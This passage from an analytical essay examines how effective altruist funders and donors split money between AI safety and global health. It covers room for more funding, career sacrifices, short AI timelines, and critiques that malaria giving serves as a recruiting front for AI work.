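The example is also too generous to nets in assuming that their return stays constant. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and thinks its 2026 grants may reach or exceed $1 billion, and it has lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness for grants from 8x to 6x. If its returns fell as steeply as those on AI work in the example, the minimum would have had to drop to about 3x. Returns in global health therefore seem to fall slowly, partly because the aid cuts have left good programmes short of money. Coefficient Giving wonders whether global health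 will have "enough concrete, fundable plans" for the billions that may be coming. If it doesn't, money that now goes to health because AI has run out of good projects might have to go back to AI.

### How much more can AI safety absorb?

Coefficient Giving is still increasing its AI safety grants, which suggests that the field can absorb more money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and expects to commit about six times as much in 2026. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million this year.

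Some of the growth in AI spending may not reflect a higher opinion of AI work. In the worked example, halving the return on nets has the same effect as doubling the value of AI work. Coefficient halved the minimum return it requires from health grants in July 2026, which would be enough to justify twice the AI spending if it compared the two causes strictly. Biosecurity commitments also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by about September 2026, which suggests a general wish to give faster.

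The field has found ways to spend money without hiring. Coefficient encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets, and a laboratory can double its spending on computing without adding researchers. Higher salaries also use up money, though they only help if the person would otherwise leave or never join. Outsiders can't tell whether the billionth dollar does nearly as much good as the first. Coefficient still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones.

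People are scarcer than money, at least for the projects Coefficient Giving most wants to fund. It describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress" in Project Tailwind, its call for founders of AI safety organisations. It is offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, running a talent scouts programme and arranging pitch days with other organisations. It wouldn't need to do this if it already had plenty of founders worth funding.

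Yet a year earlier, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Both statements can be true, because a field can have far too little money for the size of its problem and still be unable to spend much more well this year. Coefficient was also trying to recruit donors at the time, so it had an interest in stressing the need.

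Room for more funding varies a great deal within AI safety. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that groups organising the public to slow AI down have received much less than the rest of the field, and that more money would help them within weeks. Gates founded one such group and isn't a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible. Large funders may avoid politically risky campaigns or ones they think are unworkable, which would leave those campaigns short of money no matter how much research laboratories get.

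Limited room for more funding is therefore a poor reason for a small donor to give elsewhere, since $5,000 won't fill the funding gap of even one grassroots group. In the worked example, a donor with that amount should give it all to whichever cause has the higher return at the current level of spending, because the gift is too small to noticeably lower the return on either. Legal caps on political donations even favour small donors, since a billionaire can't give a campaign committee more than the cap.

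Future funding is hard to predict. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that he compares this to four or five Gates Foundations. If 1% of that money went to AI safety, the donor in the first row of the table would cut their AI gift from $600 million to $200 million, even if they were as worried about AI as before.

It could also go the other way. Chen's (2026) *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a list for a strategy summit in October, begins with the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed the AI model Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like AI company staff, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI.

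In the example, a donor with $1 billion gives $100 million to AI and $900 million to nets when others spend $500 million on AI. After an 80% crash, others spend $100 million on AI and the donor has $200 million left, all of which now does more good in AI than in nets. The donor's AI share has risen from 10% to 100%, although nobody has changed their mind about the danger. But another of Chen's commenters suggests that AI funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. If the crash also cut the value of AI work by three-quarters, the donor would give $50 million to AI and $150 million to nets.

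### Giving a career instead

Some of the people most worried about AI spend their careers on the problem but donate to other causes. A programmer might give up $100,000 a year in salary to join an AI safety group, then donate a tenth of the remaining $150,000 to buy bed nets. Donation records would include $15,000 for global health and nothing for AI, though about 87% of what the programmer gave up was for AI.

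In the 2018 survey, people who put AI first gave about as much money as others, so careers don't seem to be replacing donations. A better explanation is that some people regard their job as their contribution to AI and donate to a different cause. That fits the 2019 donations, where more than half of those who probably put the long-term future first seem to have given nothing to the two best-known funds and institutes working on it.

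Careers seem to follow beliefs about AI more closely than donations do, though the evidence is patchy. Todd's figures for 2019 show AI receiving a larger share of people's working time than of the movement's funding. In the 2022 EA Survey, more than 800 people doing direct work on a cause ranked AI and biosecurity highest on average, whereas donors in 2019 had given the most to global health. But "direct work" covers every cause, so the survey result doesn't show how many of the 800 worked on AI. Todd's comparison also predates most of the growth in AI funding, and AI's share of funding may now exceed its share of working time.

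Funding also creates jobs. If Coefficient pays for a new laboratory with 30 researchers, the number of effective altruists working on AI may go up by 30 without anybody becoming more afraid of AI. The researchers will then work among people who worry about AI, and may come to agree with them.

Careers are a weaker explanation than they used to be because pay has risen. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete for talented staff. If the programmer's pay rises by $60,000, the sacrifice falls from $100,000 to $40,000. The funder covers the $60,000 instead, so more of the cost of the same work appears in grant records.

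### Michael Dickens changes his giving

Michael Dickens, who has published his reasoning about donations for a decade, wrote in November 2024 that he had been concerned about existential risk for more than ten years but had never given directly to reduce it. He found the cause emotionally unpleasant. The suffering of animals today seemed so vast that it felt irresponsible to put anything else first, and he disliked how people talked about human extinction as if no other creatures mattered. He also distrusted the judgment of people who worked on existential risk but dismissed animals.

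For a while he supported animal groups that looked good from a longtermist point of view. Later he gave to academic research on which causes matter most, partly to avoid thinking about the question himself. Then he decided that his distaste was a bad reason to ignore his conclusions, and moved his money to AI.

Dickens's giving changed greatly, though he said his estimate of the probability of doom hadn't really risen. The threat had become more vivid, and he had come to regard misaligned AI as his most likely cause of death. The feeling of fear seems to have contributed, along with a decision to stop letting a different feeling get in the way. A survey that asked only for his probability estimate would not have shown why his giving changed.

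Dickens kept to his new priority. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he reported that he had given most of his previous year's donations to PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a halt to advanced AI development, and that he planned to keep giving to AI advocacy. By then he put the chance of doom at around 50%.

Bed nets were never his alternative, and he is unusually thoughtful about his giving, so he isn't typical of GiveWell's supporters. But the same thing could easily keep other donors giving to global health. Tuna, who was slow to feel her colleagues' urgency about AI, may be an example. A sick child is much easier to picture than a research programme that might prevent something unprecedented. If feelings like these are common, giving should lag behind stated priorities, sometimes by years. The donation surveys found roughly that between 2014 and 2019, although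 several other explanations predict the same lag.

### Doubt that AI grants help

Dickens also holds the most pessimistic view of AI grants. He doesn't expect a pause, milder regulation or technical research to prevent extinction, and thinks that if humanity survives, it will be by luck. He believes that "a large minority" of people in AI safety are predictably making the problem worse. In 2024 he pointed out that the companies that had done the most to speed up AI had all acted in the name of safety.

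The risk that an AI grant will backfire can make bed nets the better choice even for someone who thinks AI is by far the bigger problem. Suppose an AI grant either does 10 units of good per dollar or backfires and does 10 units of harm, while nets reliably do 1 unit of good. The AI grant does more expected good only if its chance of helping is above 55%. Two donors who fear AI equally but differ slightly in how much they trust AI safety groups could therefore give to different causes.

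Distrust did not lead Dickens to buy bed nets, though we might expect the most distrustful people to buy the most if it were a common reason for buying them. He trusted no grantmaker enough to follow its advice, so he reviewed AI organisations himself and favoured those that openly prioritise preventing extinction. He worried, for example, that one lobbying group's talk of an adversary reaching advanced AI first might encourage an arms race. The grantmaker he trusted most was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was then matching donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million.

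Few donors will do that much work. Someone who suspects that many AI groups are harmful, and has only an evening to decide where to give, may sensibly choose GiveWell. Karnofsky's history fits this reason better than Dickens's, because Karnofsky was wary of the Singularity Institute's work long before he led a major funder of AI safety.

In a rough 2024 model, Dickens compared grants to votes to show how a grant might achieve nothing. A vote matters only if it breaks a tie, and a grant for alignment research matters only if it pushes total spending past the amount a solution requires. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. A donation to research would be worthless if those figures were certain, but he was very unsure of them, so it had some chance of pushing spending past the required amount. With inputs he called made up,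 policy work came out about three times as good as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised that ratio above 1,000, while assuming close to even odds of solving alignment without government help made research the better choice. He admitted that he had chosen policy before he built the model.

A model like this can reverse the conclusion of the worked example. If the donor thinks the cost of a solution is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as $1 billion to $2 billion or $50 billion to $100 billion, then the chance that the next dollar is the one that achieves a solution falls in proportion to 1/*x*, as in the example. But if the donor is fairly sure that the cost is close to $100 billion, a dollar becomes more valuable as total spending approaches that figure. Heavy spending by other funders would then be a reason to give more to AI rather than switch to nets.

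Dickens has also used the simpler rule, that value falls as funding rises, to compare causes within AI. He supposed a 20% chance that an AI that serves humans would be bad for animals. Work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so an extra dollar there might do more good, even though he thinks misalignment is the likelier danger. He still gave to AI advocacy, because his favourite advocacy groups were just as neglected and because a pause in AI development would also allow more time to work on the risk to animals.

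### Results that can be measured

Donors to global health can get an estimate of what their money has done. Coefficient Giving believes, based on GiveWell's figures, that its support for GiveWell's recommendations over the past decade has saved more than 100,000 lives. Nobody can produce a comparable number for AI safety. If humanity is still here in 2050, it will be very hard to tell whether the grants helped or the danger was smaller than people thought.

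Reid calls GiveWell's recommendations "the gold standard for evidence-backed, cost-effective global health giving". Donors may prefer good evidence as much out of caution about biased reasoning as out of taste. A donor comparing an estimate from randomised trials with one from a chain of guesses should expect the second to be wrong by more, and shouldn't take it at face value just because it is larger.

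But this preference can't explain Coefficient's overall split, because its health and wellbeing teams make speculative bets too. They fund research and campaigns on the Jones Act, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient has calculated that its current minimum for such grants implies spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the law repealed ten years early. Nobody could measure afterwards whether that chance had been worth the money.

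The preference for measurable results probably does more to explain why some individuals support nets and others support AI work than why one person would split donations between them, since people who rate AI risk highly tend to be comfortable with long shots. Even so, Dickens chose protests over lobbying partly because he found them easier to judge, although he preferred lobbying in the abstract.

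### Hedging between moral views

A donor may also be unsure what matters most. Suppose someone gives 70% weight to the view that preventing extinction comes first, and 30% to the view that our strongest duties are to people who are suffering now. They could compare the expected value of each option, in which case AI could still get the whole budget if the stakes are large enough. Or they could divide the budget according to those weights, so that 30% goes to nets. Coefficient's worldview diversification is closer to the second method.

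Donors who hedge like this should support several causes at once, and advances in AI shouldn't change their split much unless they change the donors' moral views. Giving What We Can pledgers did support several causes, spreading their 2019 donations more widely than other people did. Coefficient also supports several causes, but its AI budget has changed far too much for a fixed split to fully explain its giving.

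Zvi Mowshowitz, the rationalist blogger who gave to MIRI in 2017, has another reason to support causes besides AI. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AI has to be his central focus, but that other things matter in themselves and because people need hope for the future. He wants them to see that fighting for something can change it. His example is Balsa Research rather than a malaria charity. Balsa, a small think tank he advises, works on repealing the Jones Act. It usually raises about $100,000 a year and is now asking for $650,000.

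That is a reason for someone deeply worried about AI to keep giving modestly to a second cause, but not to send most of a large fortune there. Hope is a different motive from wanting to improve the movement's reputation, though the same grant could serve both.

### If there isn't much time

Short AI timelines make AI safety more urgent, but they also make it more attractive to help people now instead of saving the money for later. *non ai grantmakers should be pricing in agi timelines more*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, puts at least a 50% chance on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) or transformative AI arriving within one to six years. It argues that grantmakers who don't work on catastrophic risks aren't acting as if they believed this. It suggests they are better prepared for a large influx of money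 from Anthropic than for anything else AI might bring.

How much good a bed net does depends on what the donor expects AI to do. Suppose a child saved by a net would otherwise live another 60 years. If everybody is certain to die in ten years, the net adds only ten years of life, a sixth as many. If the chance of extinction in ten years is 50%, the net adds 35 years on average, about 42% less than without that risk. At $5,500 per life saved, that 50% risk raises the cost of a year of life from about $92 to $157. Even a donor who is extremely pessimistic about AI would still find nets good value by most standards.

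Cash that a poor family spends this year loses none of its value at the same 50% risk, whereas a programme that raises wages only after 15 years loses half. If the value of saving a life is proportional to how long the person then lives, a net programme that GiveWell rates at 8x would fall to about 4.7x. That is still well above cash, but below GiveWell's current minimum of 6x. Donors who fear extinction therefore have reason to prefer programmes that help people soon, which weakens the case for nets relative to cash.

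Coefficient argues for faster health spending because AI may make the world so rich that poor countries need less charity later. In that case, a child saved today would live to enjoy the wealth, so nets would keep their full value or gain some. This argument and the previous one both support giving sooner, but they lead to different conclusions about what to buy.

Neither argument favours nets over AI safety if AI grants can lower the risk, because a nearer danger also raises the value of preventing it. Nets gain on AI safety only for a donor who thinks catastrophe is likely and that money can't do much about it. Such a donor could fear AI more than anyone at Coefficient does and still give only to malaria charities. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* asks for estimates that this kind of donor could use, and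 writes that if humanity can't be saved, we should still reduce suffering and let as many people as possible live for as long as humanity does.

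## Is global health a public face for a movement about AI?

Global health gets too much of the movement's money to be only a public face, but some influential effective altruists did want it to serve as one. The charge is that leaders promoted malaria charities to recruit people for AI work, and that little of the money goes to the global poor. Spending records can test the claim about money, but they can't settle the claim about intent, because donors can give the same amount whether they care about malaria or about looking good.

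### Gleiberman's argument

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) makes the case most fully. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp at the time, spent four years reading the movement's online forums without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them. She didn't interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another.

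She uses "public-facing EA" to mean the version in popular books, talks and newspaper columns, which is mostly about giving to the global poor. She uses "core EA" to mean the priorities of leaders and highly engaged members, above all AI safety and other existential risks. She argues that both versions rely on the same appealing but vague phrases, which newcomers and insiders understand differently.

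| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter wherever they live | People matter whenever they live |
| Cause neutrality | Choose malaria nets over the local animal shelter | Choose AI safety over malaria nets |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Expected-value estimates from subjective probabilities |
| The most effective charities | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety groups and technology policy institutes |

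In her account, the shared vocabulary also helps with recruitment. The Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, with many casual followers at the top and a few people at the bottom who devote their careers to its causes. Someone drawn in by malaria nets can accept each step towards AI as another application of a principle they already hold.

Some entries in the table are better evidence of double meanings than others. People who think everyone matters equally can apply that to people in other countries and to people in the future without changing what "impartiality" means. But a randomised trial and a guess about the probability of extinction are very different grounds for spending money, and a donor who joined because of the trials could fairly complain that the standard of proof had dropped.

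Gleiberman rejects the popular story that the movement began with bed nets and later drifted towards AI. Several founders were interested in existential risk early on. When Toby Ord thought of Giving What We Can in 2007, he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre led by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work on existential risk shaped the field. Nick Beckstead, another founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was writing about existential risk around 2010 and 2011 while telling journalists that his focus was poverty. But Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, publicly criticised the best-known AI charity in 2012, so the early leaders weren't all following one plan.

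The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) accepts that the movement drifted, and criticises it for losing an important early focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering. That account fits the members, who took years to rate AI as highly as global health, better than it fits Ord or Beckstead.

### What the quotations prove

The most damaging text Gleiberman quotes is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum. A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can wrote that the careers group later named 80,000 Hours was right to "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). The leader's reasoning was that the movement could direct resources to reducing existential risk if an excellent opportunity came up later.

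Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for its visibility and for eventually bringing people to "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, wrote in 2015 that its proponents should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jonas Vollmer, who helped lead the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

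These people didn't all have the same power over the movement's message. The leader of Giving What We Can and Vollmer were describing organisations they helped to run or worked closely with, while Yudkowsky and Alexander were giving advice. The posts are good evidence that some influential people saw poverty as a way to draw others into the movement, but they appeared on public websites, so they are weak evidence that anyone was hiding this. 80,000 Hours was openly putting AI at the top of its list of the world's problems by 2016, so the charge of concealment is strongest for the years before that.

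In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt draws on Gleiberman's work and goes further, concluding that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. Part of her evidence is a 2012 post in which MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, reducing existential risk dwarfs work against poverty. In the same post he said that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing. The post is weak evidence of concealment, because MacAskill was ranking the causes in public. Donors to the Against Malaria Foundation also got the nets they paid for, whatever beliefs the person who recommended the charity hoped they would adopt.

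Gleiberman (2023) makes a stronger claim about intent in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism*, which calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. On this account, the leaders' real project is to get advanced AI and biotechnology built, and talking about the dangers makes that project respectable. If she is right, malaria work provides cover for AI safety work, which in turn partly provides cover for building AI. Fear of catastrophe would then explain much less of the giving than either critics or defenders suppose.

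That description fits Bostrom, who has said it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, better than some others. It doesn't fit Michael Dickens, who pays for protests against building it.

### Did newcomers feel misled?

Some of the strongest complaints came from inside the movement. Gleiberman quotes Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 after reading mostly about global poverty, then found at a conference that the core members cared most about the far future. He agreed with their reasoning, but wrote that the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". The blogger Ozy Brennan objected in 2017 that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's AI institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples, and urged effective altruists to name the cause they thought best. Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, felt that his career coach at 80,000 Hours had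 a hidden agenda to push him towards AI.

A 2019 effective altruist guide for members warned that someone who joined out of concern about poverty might feel tricked at an event about speculative research. It still described poverty and animals as easier to talk about, but advised members to mention a wide range of causes from the start.

Other members describe changing their minds openly. One wrote in 2022 that he came for GiveWell's top charities, took several years to accept the case for longtermism, and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Another joined because of causes that help people now, and called them an on-ramp to the rest. The 2019 EA Survey found that such changes were common.

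These accounts may be too favourable, because people who felt tricked were more likely to leave and stop posting. But poverty was never the only route into the movement. Many early members first heard of it on LessWrong, which already had plenty of material about AI.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) hypothesizes that effective altruism is "partly esoteric", which falls between open persuasion and deceit. Philosophers call a moral view esoteric if its own aims give people a reason not to promote it openly. Sebo argues that doing the most good requires using that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. This needn't involve secrecy, since someone might decide that the best way to do good over a lifetime is to follow a simple rule, such as giving away a tenth of their income, and happily explain why. It becomes deceptive when the people who promote the rule hide their reasons for it. Sebo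 can't fully say how esoteric the movement is, which he treats as an empirical question.

### Reputation as a motive

Some people who cared most about AI saw malaria donations as good for the movement's image. One long-time member wrote in 2017 that success against poverty would give the movement credibility and earn respect from people who doubted its other projects. Another suggested in 2022 that large gifts to GiveWell's charities would prevent criticism, since it looks suspicious to conclude that the best way to help the world is to pay privileged people high salaries. A researcher who later joined Open Philanthropy guessed in 2019 that most longtermists gave to organisations chosen for their short-term benefits, and thought symbolic reasons might justify this. If he was right, symbolism explains some of the gap between the priorities that people worried about AI state and where they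 give.

One of the best-known quotations on this subject doesn't support the point critics use it to make. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager for the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in 2021 that he would stop prioritising nearly everything that wasn't longtermist if not for one "primary reason", which was that the community had made "implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman and Techdirt both present his only reason as a wish to preserve the public's perception of the movement, but someone can also keep a promise because breaking it would be wrong. His comment is still evidence that an influential grantmaker would have given global health very little on its merits.

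The largest funder has also paid for research on the movement's image. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* lists a grant of $88,240 in April 2024 to test how the public responds to different branding for effective altruism and longtermism.

In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) directs the suspicion at the technology industry instead. That charge could be true of some wealthy donors even if nobody at GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism ever thought about publicity.

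### Is the movement "just funding itself"?

Davis, who does not object to bed nets, argues in Jacobin that effective giving is now a distant third or fourth among the movement's priorities, behind supporting a privileged, insular community around the technology industry. He sees AI safety money as a way to spread grants among people who already belong to that community, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

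He counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient's 2025 grants for long-term and existential risk and about $150 million for global health and development, a ratio of more than three to one. Moore's estimates imply a ratio of about 1.4 to one.

The larger figure, $490 million, is plausible. If it covers the same grants as Coefficient's reported commitments of $351 million for AI safety and $65 million for biosecurity, about $74 million is left for everything else, including AI policy and general community building. In that case, AI received between 72% and 87% of the total, depending on how much of the $74 million went to AI.

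The $150 million is probably far too low. Coefficient's own total for people and farm animals implies about $300 million for people. Davis took his figures from Foerster's database, which leaves out unpublished grants. Labels may also explain some of the difference. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, labeled a $20 million grant to reduce lead exposure "Global Public Health Policy", so a narrow count of global health and development could miss it.

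Labels matter even more for training and community building. Open Philanthropy classed a University of Queensland online course about effective altruism as catastrophic-risk spending, but put a careers group called Probably Good under a separate heading. The table shows how it classed four grants.

| Grant | Amount | Funder's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting by two EA funds | $7,783,000 | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
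| Probably Good, general support | $2,000,000 | Effective Giving & Careers |
| Research on EA and longtermist branding | $88,240 | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| Existential risk course at Princeton | $27,555 | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |

The regranting money went to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's own projects. According to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, the money was meant to help grow "the community of people working to improve the long-run future". Counting the whole catastrophic-risk budget as AI research therefore includes money for courses, branding and the general growth of EA.

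Some money labelled as AI funding pays for work other than research. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* tags the centre as AI safety fieldbuilding as well as policy and advocacy. Coefficient supplied $23.1 million of the $26.0 million that the centre has received since 2022.

These labels are the best budget evidence for Gleiberman's funnel. They suggest that the main funder pays for general EA projects largely because it expects them to produce people who will work on catastrophic risks. The funder says so in public grant descriptions, but few students taking an introductory course are likely to read them.

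Davis's word "increasingly" is harder to defend. If Coefficient's figures for all its AI safety commitments are comparable with Berger's for technical research alone, commitments to security and fieldbuilding grew from $122 million in 2024 to $194 million in 2025, but their share of the total fell from 73% to 55% as the share for research grew.

Davis could also count grants to these researchers as self-funding, since many of them are effective altruists, but a funder of any small field mostly pays people who think the field matters. Davis also argues that much safety research has made AI more capable without making it safe. If he is right, the grants have backfired, but that doesn't mean the funders intended to help a community of friends or speed up AI.

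Similarly, Gleiberman gives no totals by cause. She uses individual grants and property purchases to show what the movement's core cares about, including $22.8 million from Open Philanthropy to buy and renovate Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as an events venue. She puts the movement's spending on such properties at more than $44 million. Those purchases deserve scrutiny, but Maule projected that 54% of the movement's money would go to global health in 2022, the year it bought several of the properties.

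### Does the spending fit either account?

Defenders usually answer the charge with results. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the nets are only for show, but it doesn't answer Gleiberman, who accepts that many donors do admirable work and that people throughout the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. Alexander is also an awkward person to cite on intent because he had once advised keeping quiet about AI, though by the time he wrote his defence he was listing work on AI among the movement's achievements.

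If global health were only a recruiting expense, the main funder would spend little more than it needed to look credible, and would cut the budget once it found a cheaper way to recruit. Coefficient's $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations doesn't fit that pattern. Even if the money brought 3,000 additional people into AI work, which is more than the number who rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey, each would cost $1.5 million. Kairos, which runs programs that lead directly into AI safety, has $50 million for two years, about one-ninetieth as much as Coefficient's total for GiveWell's recommendations.

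The history only partly supports Gleiberman's account. By about 2017, leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that mass publicity was attracting people who misunderstood the movement, and they began to recruit a smaller number of people who already leaned towards its core ideas. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy decided to give most of its money outside global health. Both changes fit that account. But Good Ventures began giving to GiveWell's charities in 2011, about four years before its partners started building the field of AI safety. It made its largest pledges to those charities in 2026, when AI safety already had plenty of recruiters of its own.

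Protecting the movement's reputation is a better explanation for such large sums than recruitment, since a funder under political attack might pay a lot for goodwill. Coefficient announced most of the $4.5 billion in late November 2026, after months of attacks on effective altruism over AI. But it had made the first promise in July, and it gives other reasons for the funding. It's impossible to tell from the budget whether goodwill was one of several motives.

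The evidence also counts against the idea that the movement is mainly about global health. The most engaged members want more resources for longtermist causes than for global health, and money to build the movement often comes from the catastrophic-risk budget.

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of who belongs to the movement. Gleiberman defines it by its founders, leaders, funders and most engaged members. She calls people who give to malaria charities because of the movement's popular books "grassroots effective altruists" and considers them only partly inside it. Counts of donations include those people, along with many GiveWell donors who have never heard of the movement. AI is far more prominent under her definition, but that definition still includes Coefficient, which gave about a third of its 2025 money to global health. Students who join a university EA group today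 will probably hear a lot about AI, but regular GiveWell donors may never hear about it from GiveWell.
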